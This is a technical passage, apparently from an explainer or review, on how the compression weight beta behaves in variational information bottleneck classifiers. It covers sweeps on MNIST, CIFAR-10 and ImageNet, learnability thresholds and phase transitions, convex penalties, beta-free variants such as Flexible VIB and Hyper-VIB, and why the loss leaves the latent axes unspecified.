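No such formula exists for handwriting or photographs, so Alemi and colleagues trained the same network at many values of β. On MNIST, their 256-dimensional VIB misclassified 1.13% of the 10,000 test images at β = 0.001, while a comparable network without a bottleneck misclassified 1.38%, or 25 more images. Two other techniques that discourage overconfident predictions, label smoothing and a confidence penalty, misclassified 1.40% and 1.36% in the same experiment. But an earlier paper had reported 1.23% and 1.17% for them,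 and the lower of those rates is equivalent to four more errors than VIB made.

At very small β, the network overfitted, making more errors on test images than on training images. The encoder's noise shrank towards zero, so the encoder became nearly deterministic. The code held more information about the training labels, but not necessarily about the test labels.

The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was between roughly 10 and 100 bits per image. Above about 0.01, the error rose sharply. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the code holding less than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits about the image, too little to tell ten classes apart.

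That may describe what happened, but it doesn't explain why it happened at such a low weight. In the earlier example with ten digits and eight handwriting styles, the code that recorded only the digit was best at every β between 0 and 1. MNIST labels have almost no noise, so the exact bottleneck should also keep the digit until β is close to 1. The rise near 0.01 probably reflects the fixed Gaussian prior, the simple decoder or the training procedure more than any limit in the data.

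In a second experiment on the same dataset, the same group used a two-dimensional code whose noise could be correlated across dimensions. This model was less accurate overall than the one with the larger code, but its predictions were still good at β = 0.1, ten times the weight at which the larger code had failed.

In the two-dimensional code, the ellipses that represent the images' codes grow relative to the distances between them as β rises. Ellipses for images of the same digit overlap first. At β = 0.1, a viewer can still tell which class an image belongs to, but can hardly tell which image of that class it is. At higher weights the classes overlap too, and past a critical value the encoding collapses and loses essentially all the class information.

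For a harder test, Alemi and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a VIB with 1,024 latent dimensions on the 1,536 features that a pretrained network computes from each photograph just before its final layer.

| Model | Accuracy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.4% | – |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |
| VIB, β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
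| Same small network, no noise or penalty | 78.75% | – |

Compression improved the added network's accuracy by more than a percentage point but did not beat the original network, which the paper attributes to training time or poorly chosen settings. The drop from 10,000 bits to 45 overstates how much information about the images was removed. Picking out one image from a training set of a million takes only about 20 bits, so a code can't carry more than that about which image it came from. Nearly all of the 10,000 bits must therefore be misfit between the codes and the prior, and the 45 bits must also include some misfit if they were measured on the training images. The sweep does show that a network can discard most of the precision in its code and classify better.

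Larger weights also changed how the networks responded to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. On ImageNet, an attack altered 30 photographs to make the classifier label them "soccer ball". It succeeded every time against the networks without a bottleneck, but only 17 times out of 30 against VIB at β = 0.01. The attack on VIB also required larger changes to the images, with an average distance of 43.3 compared with 14.4 for the original network. The protection was only partial, because VIB still mislabeled all 30 altered images.

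On MNIST, accuracy under a strong attack was zero for ordinary networks and much higher for VIB over a broad range of weights. Some of that robustness remained as the weight β went to zero, so compression can't be the whole explanation. Alemi and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to the form of the classifier, which their Gaussian noise makes approximately quadratic.

### Why mild compression can raise test accuracy

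Although discarding information can never help a predictor that knows the true probabilities, it can help a network that learns from a limited number of examples. Some of the discarded information reflects coincidences in those examples. A training set of 60,000 digits contains many of these, such as a smudge on several sevens. If the code is precise enough to record the smudge, the decoder can use it, which lowers the training error but not the test error.

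The penalty per bit does not directly rule this out. At β = 0.001, an encoder could use 1,000 extra nats on one awkward training image and still lower the loss if that reduced the image's cross-entropy by more than 1 nat. The noise probably matters more. Once the network classifies an image confidently, the image's cross-entropy is close to zero and barely changes if the code becomes noisier. The penalty still favours more noise, however small β is, so training widens the cloud of codes for that image until predictions begin to suffer.

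When the bottleneck keeps each image's latent distribution wide, the decoder has to give the right answer across a region, not just at one point. A test image that differs slightly from the training images is then likely to land where the decoder is already reliable. At β = 0, nothing keeps the distributions wide, and the encoder can reduce its training loss by shrinking them. If β is too high, the distributions for different classes overlap, and the network loses information it needs for both training and test images.

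### Sweeps from 2026

Recent sweeps on other tasks have the same general shape, often with a broad, shallow optimum. *EIB-Net* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, reached a validation accuracy of 97.17% at β = 0.001. Weights ten times smaller and ten times larger each reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be random variation between training runs. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) found the most robust performance with its main compression weight near 0.01. At weights of 0.1 to 1.0, the codes moved too close to the prior and lost information the task required, and poor choices for the model's other settings hurt performance more.

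Noise in the input can change which weight gives the highest accuracy. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) varied the weight β and the amount of Gaussian noise in the input to a spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses. Under light noise, the weight made almost no difference. Under heavier noise, smaller weights generally gave higher accuracy, but accuracy also had a local peak at a moderately larger weight. The peak may occur because compression removes the details that noise disturbs most easily, though a single local peak is weak evidence for this.

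In the largest of these sweeps, Tavakoli and Bose compared two ways of training a model at the same β. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of colour photographs), with eight values of β and ten random starts. In the first method, they trained a complete VIB for each β. In the second, they trained a single network without compression, froze it, and then trained only a small compressor and a decoder for each β.

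Averaged over the weights and datasets, the complete VIBs reached an accuracy of 57.3% and the frozen network 65.6%. Almost all the difference came from strong compression, where the complete VIBs collapsed. At weaker compression, with β at or below 0.036, the complete VIBs did worse on cross-entropy and on calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The frozen network also took about half the time.

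If a complete VIB collapses at some weight in a sweep, but a small compressor on top of frozen features still classifies well at that weight, then compression alone doesn't explain the collapse. The complete VIB probably collapses because it learns its features and its compressor at the same time. Early in training, the features don't yet help classification, so a high penalty can push the codes onto the prior before the network learns any that do.

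Tavakoli and Bose also prove that freezing the features does not worsen the objective at any β if the features F(X) keep all the information the input X contains about the target Y. Otherwise, how much the objective worsens depends on the information lost, I(X;Y|F(X)). Their guarantee is loose, because with ten classes, losing only 0.01 nats allows the objective to be worse by up to 0.41 nats.

### The weight at which nothing can be learnt

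Some collapse is unavoidable, because at a high enough β the best code is an empty one, which ignores the input. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens. They call a dataset learnable at a given β if some code achieves a better value of the objective than an empty code does. A dataset that is learnable at one β is learnable at every smaller β, so there is a single threshold above which the empty code is best.

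The threshold is the highest ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) that any code can achieve, or the most bits about the target per bit about the input. If β exceeds it, any code that keeps information about the input scores worse than one that keeps none. The threshold is exactly 1 for classification with noise-free labels and lower when labels are partly random, because then even a perfect description of the image does not determine the label.

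Wu and colleagues tested this on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, trained VIB models on the corrupted labels and measured accuracy on the true ones. The models did no better than guessing when β was above 0.31, but accuracy rose steeply just below that value.

A formula in the paper gives a lower bound on the threshold from any subset Ω of the inputs:

threshold ≥ [Σ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1] / [1/p(Ω) − 1],

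where the sum runs over the labels. Take Ω to be the zeros, half of the images. Of these, 80% have the label 0 and 20% the label 1, and each label makes up half of the dataset. The numerator is 0.64/0.5 + 0.04/0.5 − 1 = 0.36 and the denominator is 1, so the exact problem should be learnable up to at least β = 0.36. The VIB models needed a slightly lower weight. Part of the reason may be that a network of limited size cannot separate the classes perfectly. In the same set of experiments, encoders with 128 units per hidden layer needed weaker compression before they learned anything than encoders with 512 did.

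For two equally common classes, the same formula gives a bound of (1 − 2f)², where f is the fraction of flipped labels. The bound falls from 0.64 when 10% of labels are flipped to 0.16 when 30% are. Wu and colleagues report that with very noisy labels the transition can occur at a weight of about 0.002. On such a dataset, a weight of 0.01, which gave the best accuracy on ImageNet, would prevent the model from learning anything.

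The subset that gives the highest bound, which the paper calls the conspicuous subset, also indicates what a model will learn first as β decreases. It tends to be large, with labels that the model can predict confidently and that are rare among the remaining images. In the paper's experiment on the full MNIST dataset, a network trained to find a closely related soft grouping separated most of the ones from all the other digits. Ones look alike and are easy to recognise, so a person might plausibly make this distinction first too.

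Twenty per cent label noise had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10. The method predicted a threshold of 0.954, and VIB models began to beat chance at that value. The result differed from the MNIST experiment because mislabelled CIFAR-10 images mostly received the labels of similar classes: 28% of cats were labelled "dog", and 15% of cars were labelled "truck". Vehicles and animals were rarely confused, so a code that recorded only whether an image showed a vehicle or an animal would predict almost perfectly which of the two groups its label belonged to. Given the published noise rates, that distinction alone puts the threshold at about 0.97 or higher, if the images leave no doubt about the true class. A heavily compressed model can therefore learn these broad categories before it learns the ten individual classes.

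### Why classes appear one at a time

The learnability threshold is the first of a series of phase transitions. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) looks for the rest, and defines a transition by the curvature of the loss. At the best encoder for a given β, no small change to the encoder lowers the loss, so the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction. At most weights, this remains true if β is reduced slightly while the encoder is kept fixed. At a transition, the same reduction makes the loss curve downwards in some direction, so the minimum becomes a saddle point. Moving the encoder in that direction lowers the loss by separating inputs that the code had treated alike.

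To find these points, Wu and Fischer use the maximum correlation between X and Y, which is the highest correlation that any function of the image can have with any function of the label. With two equally common digits and 20% flipped labels, the best functions both assign +1 to one digit and −1 to the other. They agree 80% of the time and disagree 20% of the time, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Its square, 0.36, is the bound calculated above. In the Gaussian example, the maximum correlation is 0.9, and its square, 0.81, is the weight at which the code becomes empty.

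Once a code has captured part of the relationship between input and target, the next transition occurs when β falls to the square of the correlation that remains among inputs with the same code value. The code then gains a new component of the relationship. Canonical correlation analysis also extracts components in order of strength, but the code's components can be nonlinear. For classification, Wu and Fischer conjecture that the number of transitions is at most one less than the number of classes, because each transition separates at least one more class.

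The first test of the theory used a dataset with three possible inputs and three possible labels, small enough for an exact solution. The observed transitions matched the predicted ones, at β = 0.484 and β = 0.178. As β fell below 0.484, the code separated one input from the other two, and below 0.178 it separated those two from each other.

Such a transition can look more sudden when β is sampled coarsely. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) studies a random bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. It describes a jump from no information to nearly the full bit at a weight of about 0.6. In the exact solution, the information the best code carries about the input rises steeply but continuously as β falls below a threshold of 0.64, reaching 0.17 bits at β = 0.62 and 0.70 bits at β = 0.5.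 A sweep with only a few weights would miss the values in between.

Accuracy can change more abruptly than information. A classifier outputs the most probable class, so a slight shift in the probabilities can change its answer for many images. Two models trained at almost the same β can therefore have nearly equal rates but clearly different accuracies.

Wu and Fischer estimated the transitions on real images without a full sweep. They trained one ordinary classifier to estimate each image's label probabilities, then applied the exact bottleneck algorithm to those probabilities. They first tested the method on the MNIST digits 0 to 3, with a different amount of label noise for each digit, and it predicted three transitions. In models trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck, the digits became learnable in order of increasing label noise (2, 3, 0, 1) as compression weakened.

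The first two predicted transitions closely matched the weights at which the models began to recognise 3 and 0. The digit 1, whose labels were by far the noisiest, became learnable at a stronger compression than predicted. Wu and Fischer suggest that the gap between the variational loss and the exact objective may explain this difference. This order means that a compressed model may fail to learn a class because its labels are unreliable, even if the class is important and visually easy to recognise.

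The largest test used CIFAR-10 with the same 20% label noise as before. Wu and Fischer trained 251 VIB models, each with a ten-dimensional code, at weights between β = 1 and β = 0.17. At several weights, the code's information about the input and about the label changed slope, and accuracy jumped. The method predicted nine transitions, one fewer than the number of classes. It accurately located the start of learning and many of the clearest early jumps. It predicted no transitions between β = 0.83 and β = 0.62, where both amounts of information grew smoothly.

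The match was worse at lower weights, where the method seemed to miss some visible transitions. Accuracy did not always improve as compression weakened, and just above β = 0.5 it fell as β decreased. All of these measurements used the training set with its noisy labels, so they show when a model begins to fit a class, not how well it would recognise new images.

These models also help explain the early rise in error in the 2016 sweep on MNIST. They learned CIFAR-10 at weights close to 1, about a hundred times the weight at which the 256-dimensional MNIST code began to fail, even though CIFAR-10 is harder and a fifth of its labels were wrong. Three design choices probably helped. The prior was a learned mixture of 500 Gaussians instead of a single fixed one, the code had only ten dimensions, and the weight started at 0.01 and rose to its final value during training. The theoretical threshold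 is a property of the data, but how close a network can get to it depends on its design and training.

Similar steps appear when researchers limit the size of the code directly instead of raising β. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) compressed DNA sequences into a small number of filters that predict how active a gene is. As the number of filters grew, the information about gene activity rose in sharp steps separated by plateaus. For a gene under simple repression, it stopped rising at two filters, which matches the number of proteins that regulate the gene. According to the paper, extra filters first refine the most relevant feature, and the next feature enters only when the first is complete. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, the stages overlap, because the second dimension appears when the first has captured 0.99 of its 1.20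 bits about the target.

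## When does the weight fail to control the trade-off, and how is it chosen?

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that, when the input fully determines the label, different values of β in the exact objective do not each give a different compromise between accuracy and compression. Researchers who train models at several values usually expect that they will. Most image classification meets this condition. Even if people would disagree about an image, a training set normally contains it only once, with one label, so the image determines the label within the training data.

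### A frontier with a single corner

Suppose again that the ten digits are equally common, so H(Y) = 3.32 bits. No code can hold more bits about the digit than it holds about the image, or more than 3.32 bits about the digit. On the information plane, these limits form a line of slope one that rises from zero to 3.32 bits, then a flat line. When the image determines the digit, the ideal frontier follows both lines. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved this for the sloped line using a code that copies the label with probability α and otherwise discards it. If the code outputs a blank when it discards the label, it carries 3.32α bits about the image and the same amount about the digit, so varying α covers the whole slope.

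Since I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) on the slope, the objective there equals (1 − β) I(X;Z). For any β below 1, this grows with I(X;Z), so the best code on the slope is at its upper end. On the flat part, the objective is 3.32 − β I(X;Z), which falls as I(X;Z) increases. Every β between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same optimum, at the corner where the code contains only the digit.

| What the code records | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
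|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The digit, half the time | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| The digit | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.99 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The digit and 3 bits of style | 6.32 | 3.32 | 2.69 | 0.16 | −2.37 | −3.00 |

Each of the first 3.32 bits that the representation keeps about the input adds one bit of information about the label, and further bits add nothing. The best representation therefore keeps all 3.32 bits at any β below one and none at any β above it. In the Gaussian example, each further bit added less than the last, so each β led to a different number of bits being kept.

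Any β between 0 and 1 will find the corner, which suits someone who wants the most compressed code that loses nothing about the label. This is a problem for people who would give up some accuracy for a simpler code. A little label noise barely helps them, because if the labels differ from a deterministic rule by a small amount ε, the best codes lie within a distance of order −ε ln ε from the corner, or about 0.05 nats for ε = 0.01, up to a constant factor.

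A second caveat, which matters more for interpretability, is that a code on the frontier need not be a useful summary of the input. Suppose a code for ImageNet has room for only half of the label information. It could merge border collies with golden retrievers and keep both apart from teapots. It could also output the exact label half the time and a blank otherwise, and the objective would give it the same score. The deterministic information bottleneck, which penalises the entropy of the code instead of I(X;Z), rules out blanking labels at random. But if the classes are equally common, it still gives the same score to grouping collies with retrievers as to grouping collies with teapots.

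Kolchinsky and colleagues' other caveat is that if a network labels every training image correctly, its layers cannot trade prediction for compression. The last hidden layer must hold all the information about the label, so every earlier layer must too. Later layers can hold less information about the image, but no less about the label. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested that early layers preserve more predictive information and later layers lose some of it in exchange for compression. Their demonstration used an artificial task with noisy labels, to which Kolchinsky and colleagues' argument does not apply.

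Kolchinsky and colleagues trained two-dimensional codes on MNIST with the nonlinear IB method, running the training 20 times for each β and keeping the run with the best objective. The ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of solution on the training images. At β = 0, the code held about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image. At small positive weights, it held only the digit, in ten compact clusters, and at weights above about 0.45 it collapsed. In theory, the collapse should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation.

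### Penalties that reach the rest of the slope

To fix this, Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed penalising the square of the information, β I(X;Z)². Each further bit then adds a larger penalty than the last, so the best code can lie partway up the slope. On the slope, the objective is I − βI², which peaks at I = 1/(2β). A 2-bit code of the digits therefore needs β = 0.25, and a 1-bit code needs β = 0.5. Unlike the ordinary weight, this one depends on the unit of information, so the 2-bit code needs β = 0.36 if information is measured in nats.

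With the squared penalty, the MNIST codes formed ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. At β = 0.2, the formula gives 2.5 nats, more than the 2.30 nats in the label. The ideal code would therefore still separate all ten digits, but the network had already merged some. The groups also had little meaning. In one run with three clusters, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third, but other runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently, so the grouping was partly an accident of training.

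*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) showed that the squared penalty can be replaced by β u(I(X;Z)) for any function u that is increasing and strictly convex, meaning that it gets steeper as information grows. The weight that selects a given point on the frontier is the frontier's slope there divided by the slope of u. When the labels are deterministic, the frontier's slope is 1, so one can choose the amount of information first and calculate the weight from it.

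Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues also proposed the penalty exp(η(I(X;Z) − r)), where r is the desired amount of information and η is large. The penalty is negligible below r and enormous just above it. On the slope, the solution is I = r − ln(ηβ)/η. With η = 200, multiplying β by 100 moves the solution by only 0.023 bits, so the exact weight hardly matters. They aimed for 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted into six types, and reached roughly those amounts over a range of weights. The TREC-6 result shows that the penalty can control compression, but it doesn't show a trade-off with accuracy, because identifying one of six classes takes at most 2.58 bits.

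Choosing the shape of u involves a compromise, because a nearly straight penalty has the same problem as the original, while a very steep one makes many different weights produce almost the same code. With the gentler penalties on MNIST, information about the label fell in steps that matched the number of clusters in the code, although Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues had no proof of the connection.

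### Why real sweeps can still look gradual

The exact result seems to conflict with results from training ordinary VIBs. In Tavakoli and Bose's sweep, which used 5,000 images per dataset, accuracy and rate declined over the whole range. The table gives averages on test images over ten random starts.

| β | MNIST accuracy | MNIST rate, nats | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 rate, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
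| 0.005 | 95.9% | 14.61 | 58.0% | 20.76 |
| 0.036 | 94.5% | 6.16 | 54.2% | 6.45 |
| 0.134 | 91.1% | 3.79 | 41.9% | 2.41 |
| 0.259 | 86.3% | 2.94 | 26.7% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 67.7% | 1.89 | 10.3% | 0.00 |

At β = 0.5, the MNIST codes had an average rate of 1.89 nats, less than the 2.30 nats in the label, yet the classifier still labeled two-thirds of the images correctly. Optimizing the exact objective would never select such a point on a straight, sloping part of the trade-off curve.

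The main reason is probably that VIB penalises the rate rather than I(X;Z). With a Gaussian encoder and prior, encoding the last part of the label information adds far more to the rate than encoding the first. In the earlier even-or-odd example, a blurred code had a rate of 0.82 nats and reduced the cross-entropy by 0.58 nats. Sharpening it added another 2.99 nats to the rate but reduced the cross-entropy by only a further 0.11 nats. Tavakoli and Bose fitted the Gaussian prior to the codes, but doing so here would change the 0.82 and 2.99 only to 0.80 and 3.00. The frontier between cross-entropy and rate therefore bends even when the ideal frontier is straight. The nonlinear IB method has no prior, so a network can move its clusters far apart without being penalised for the distance, which may be why its MNIST codes jumped straight from ten clusters to one.

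Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified version of the VIB loss in *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, and the solution also changes smoothly with β. They assumed equally common classes and replaced the decoder's log-probability with a quadratic approximation around z = 0. In the best solution, the distance of each class's mean from zero is proportional to √(1 − β), and the noise has variance β. The rate is therefore ½(d − 1) ln(1/β) nats for d classes. With ten classes, the rate is 20.7 nats at β = 0.01, 10.4 at 0.1 and 3.1 at 0.5, and it reaches zero only at β = 1.

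Averaging over random starts can also make a sudden collapse look gradual, because the mean accuracy of some working models and some collapsed ones can be a value that no single model had. When Tavakoli and Bose trained VIBs on all four datasets together, collapse set in at different weights for different random starts, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at β = 0.259 was about seven percentage points either side of the mean.

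### Searching for a weight

Most researchers choose β by grid search, training a model at each of several weights and keeping the weight that performs best on validation data. *Layer-wise Learning of Stochastic Neural Networks with Information Bottleneck* (2017), for example, set aside the last 10,000 training images for validation, tried weights in powers of ten, and retrained from scratch on the full training set with the best one. For VIB, the best weight was 0.001 on MNIST and 0.0001 on CIFAR-10.

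A coarse grid of weights can miss a narrow optimum. *WaterVIB* (2026) used a bottleneck to hide a message in an image so that it survives when an AI model regenerates the image. Without a bottleneck, 20.93% of the message's bits were wrong. The error fell to 11.59% at β = 0.00015 and rose sharply above 0.0002. By contrast, results in the earlier sweep for detecting AI-generated images hardly changed over a hundredfold range of weights.

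The learnability threshold of Wu and colleagues can rule out weights that are too high, but it does not identify the best of those that remain. Choosing the best-scoring of many models also favours runs that scored well by chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) extends a post-training selection method with statistical guarantees to the bottleneck problem, replacing both mutual informations with estimates. Exact optimisation is also hard in general. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* extends its hardness result to every fixed β between 0 and 1, although the problem is easy when labels are deterministic, because copying the label solves it.

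*Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* argues against a uniform KL penalty because it removes subtle but useful features along with the noise, since both appear as weak variations. This is only partly right, because the prediction term rewards useful features and not noise, so a useful feature survives if it reduces the loss by more than β per nat. A rare or faint feature may fall short of that threshold, or the network may never find it. *TIB* (2026), a method for finding which parts of an input a model relies on, adjusts the amount of information for each example. It compared a default weight of 0.1 with the best value from a grid between 0.0001 and 0.1, and credits the per-example adjustment with making the method less dependent on one global weight.

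Another approach is to change β during a single run. Starting low and raising it, as in Wu and Fischer's CIFAR-10 models, lets the network learn useful features before the penalty becomes strong. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* gives a more formal method. Starting from a solution at one β, it uses the curvature of the loss to calculate how the best encoder will move when β changes slightly. This avoids restarting the search at each β, which can lead to a different local optimum. However, the calculation inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a large network, and it fails at a phase transition, where the curvature in some direction reaches zero.

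It is also possible to fix the rate and let the price adjust. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple rule:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (current rate − target rate)).

If the target is 3 nats, the current rate is 5 and the step size is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.02. The paper's experiments used fixed weights, which worked well enough. Adjusting the weight to reach a target rate should work where the frontier is curved. Where it is straight, no weight holds the code at an intermediate point, so the weight could swing back and forth while the code alternates between encoding the full label and encoding nothing. A convex penalty would prevent that.

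Similar controllers are more common for VAEs. *L-VAE* (2025) describes ControlVAE, which adjusts β at each step to bring the KL divergence to a chosen value, and DynamicVAE, which starts with a large β and lowers it for a smoother change. *L-VAE* points out that both methods replace one setting with a target, a starting weight and the controller's constants. Training β by gradient descent along with the network would not work, because the VIB loss is always lowest at β = 0.

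### One training for every weight

Flexible VIB, which Kudo and colleagues built on their simplified loss, does not require choosing β before training. In their solution, β rescales the class means and sets the noise but doesn't change the directions of the means. For ten digits, the unscaled means are ten equally spaced points in nine dimensions, each at distance 3 from zero. A network learns to map each image to the point for its class by minimising squared error, with no β in the loss. After training, a user picks any β, multiplies the network's output by √(1 − β) and adds noise of variance β. The decoder's weights come from a formula. Kudo and colleagues prove that reducing the squared error improves the simplified objective at every β below 1.

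As a side effect, the approximation limits the best model's confidence to 99.96% for ten classes and 88% for two. Kudo and colleagues correct this by rescaling the decoder's scores so that the highest confidence is 99.7%. The rescaling doesn't change the code or the predicted class.

They tested the method on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a set of heart recordings. On the training data, its curves of prediction against rate were close to those of separately trained VIBs. On test data, it predicted better than those VIBs at a given rate on every dataset except the heart recordings. In the MNIST setting, one training run took 439 seconds, compared with 528 for a VIB at a single weight. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

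| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 92.14% | 6.04% |
| VIB | 92.22% | 1.72% |
| VIB with squared penalty | 92.23% | 1.86% |
| Flexible VIB, β = 0 | 92.35% | 4.43% |
| Flexible VIB, β from a grid | 92.38% | 1.88% |
| Flexible VIB, β tuned continuously | – | 1.02% |

The choice of β hardly affected accuracy but strongly affected calibration, where fine adjustment after training helped most. On CIFAR-10, Flexible VIB reached 86.55% accuracy, compared with 87.94% for the network without a bottleneck. Its lead in calibration came from SVHN and the heart recordings, and a standard calibration method did better on the other three datasets. Kudo and colleagues didn't test interpretability. The design makes the classes easy to tell apart in the latent space, but the distances between them don't show how similar they are. For example, the target point for the digit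 4 is as far from the point for 9 as from the point for 1.

*Hyper-VIB* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes the network depend on the bottleneck weight β. It multiplies each unit's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which varies with log β and is set by two extra learned numbers per unit. Training uses many values of β between 0.00001 and 1, so a single run covers the whole range. This took 696 seconds on MNIST, compared with 3,103 for a grid search, and 31,640 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 236,800. At every value of β, Hyper-VIB performed as well as or better than a separately trained VIB, and the best values of β were similar for both methods.

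Hyper-VIB stayed accurate at high weights, where separate VIBs deteriorated quickly. Peng and colleagues present this as robustness, but they plot performance against β, not rate. A shared network might stay accurate at a high weight because it compresses less than it should at that weight. The published algorithm also draws β uniformly from the range, so about 99% of its training steps use weights above 0.01, although smaller weights gave the best results.

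Sharing one network across values of β does not always save time. Tavakoli and Bose tested a different design that also takes β as an input, and trained it for as many steps as eight separate VIBs combined. Training took 489 seconds, compared with 293 for the separate VIBs, but average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.9%. At β = 0.5, the shared network reached 45% accuracy, while the separate VIBs averaged 28%.

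### Why β alone does not describe a model

The same β can leave codes usable on one dataset but with almost no information on another. In the sweep by Tavakoli and Bose, VIBs with the same architecture and β = 0.259 had an average rate of 2.94 nats on MNIST, 1.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on SVHN.

The meaning of β also depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy has the same unit as the rate, but squared error has the squared unit of the target. Peng and colleagues used squared error to estimate the travel time of radio signals. Changing such a target from microseconds to nanoseconds multiplies the squared error by a million, so a weight of 0.01 has to become 10,000 to have the same effect. Software that averages the KL divergence over latent dimensions instead of summing it also weakens the penalty, by a factor of 256 for a 256-dimensional code.

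In theory, the size of the code should matter less. In Kudo and colleagues' solution, ten classes need only nine dimensions, and any others would match the prior and add no penalty. During training, however, the penalties add up. If every dimension is 0.1 nats away from the prior, the total is 0.2 nats for a two-dimensional code and 25.6 nats for a 256-dimensional one. This may partly explain why the larger MNIST code in the 2016 experiments failed at a much lower weight than the two-dimensional one.

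Comparing methods at equal β can therefore mislead. The compressors on frozen features were more accurate on average than complete VIBs, but at β = 0.005 their rate was 13.6 nats, against 19.0 for complete VIBs. When Tavakoli and Bose plotted cross-entropy against the measured rate, the two methods had nearly the same cross-entropy below 2.5 nats, and complete VIBs had lower cross-entropy above about 3 nats. The frozen version did better on average because it kept a useful rate at high weights, not because it predicted better at a given rate.

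A useful frontier therefore gives the rate, the test accuracy and the spread over random starts at each β. Kolchinsky and colleagues kept the best of 20 runs, which shows what a method can achieve. Tavakoli and Bose instead averaged ten runs, so their results are closer to what a user can expect. Comparing models with different priors also requires a common estimate of I(X;Z), because the rate includes the mismatch with the prior. When accuracy barely changes with β, as in some concept models, the rate can show whether the code became more compressed or the weight had little effect.

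## Does compression alone give the latent dimensions a meaning?

The rate limits how much information a code can hold, and the accuracy measures how well the model predicts from that code. A reader cannot learn from either number what a high value on, for example, the third latent dimension means.

Compression does reduce the number of latent dimensions a reader has to interpret. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* describes an MNIST model with 15 latent dimensions, trained with its rate pulled towards a set target. After training, seven dimensions had an average KL divergence from the prior of about 8, and the other eight had about 0.003. A reader can ignore those eight, and the gap is so wide that the exact threshold for counting a dimension as active hardly matters.

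Compression also merges inputs that imply the same prediction. In the earlier toy example, the digit-only code has ten values, and a reader can work out what each one means by looking at a few images that share it. The full copy has 80 values, and the reader would also have to discover that handwriting style doesn't affect the prediction.

But these benefits apply to the code as a whole. Interpreting a code one dimension at a time also requires the axes to point in meaningful directions, which the bottleneck objective neither rewards nor penalizes.

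### Why the loss does not choose the axes

The exact information bottleneck objective gives a code and any invertible recoding of it the same score. In the VIB loss, stretching a code changes the rate because it moves the code away from the standard Gaussian prior. Rotating the code still leaves the rate the same, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation.

To see this, let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. Suppose the encoder can output any Gaussian, with mean μ and a full covariance matrix Σ that allows correlated noise. Rotate its output to mean Rμ and covariance RΣRᵀ, and let a new decoder q′ undo the rotation before it predicts, so that q′(y|z) = q(y|Rᵀz). With k latent dimensions, the two parts of the loss become

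prediction: E[ln q′(y|Rz)] = E[ln q(y|RᵀRz)] = E[ln q(y|z)]

rate: ½(‖Rμ‖² + tr RΣRᵀ − ln det RΣRᵀ − k) = ½(‖μ‖² + tr Σ − ln det Σ − k).

If the prior is a standard Gaussian and the encoder can output any covariance, rotating the latent code and having the decoder undo the rotation leaves both the prediction term and the compression term unchanged for every input. For example, if one code records a digit's slant on its first axis and its thickness on the second, rotating it by 45 degrees produces a code whose axes record the sum and the difference of the two. Both codes have the same loss at every β, so raising β does not make training favor the one that separates slant from thickness.

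Alemi and colleagues used this kind of encoder for their two-dimensional MNIST plots. The clusters and the distances between them are real features of the code, but the horizontal and vertical directions are arbitrary.

### What a diagonal encoder changes

Most VIB models and VAEs use a more limited encoder, which outputs one standard deviation per dimension and no correlations. Its covariance matrix is therefore diagonal. Rotation usually makes such a matrix non-diagonal, so the encoder cannot always represent the rotated distribution. Rolinek and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restriction, which researchers had adopted for convenience, pushes a VAE towards particular axes. Small changes in different latent dimensions come to move the decoder's output in perpendicular directions, much as in principal component analysis.

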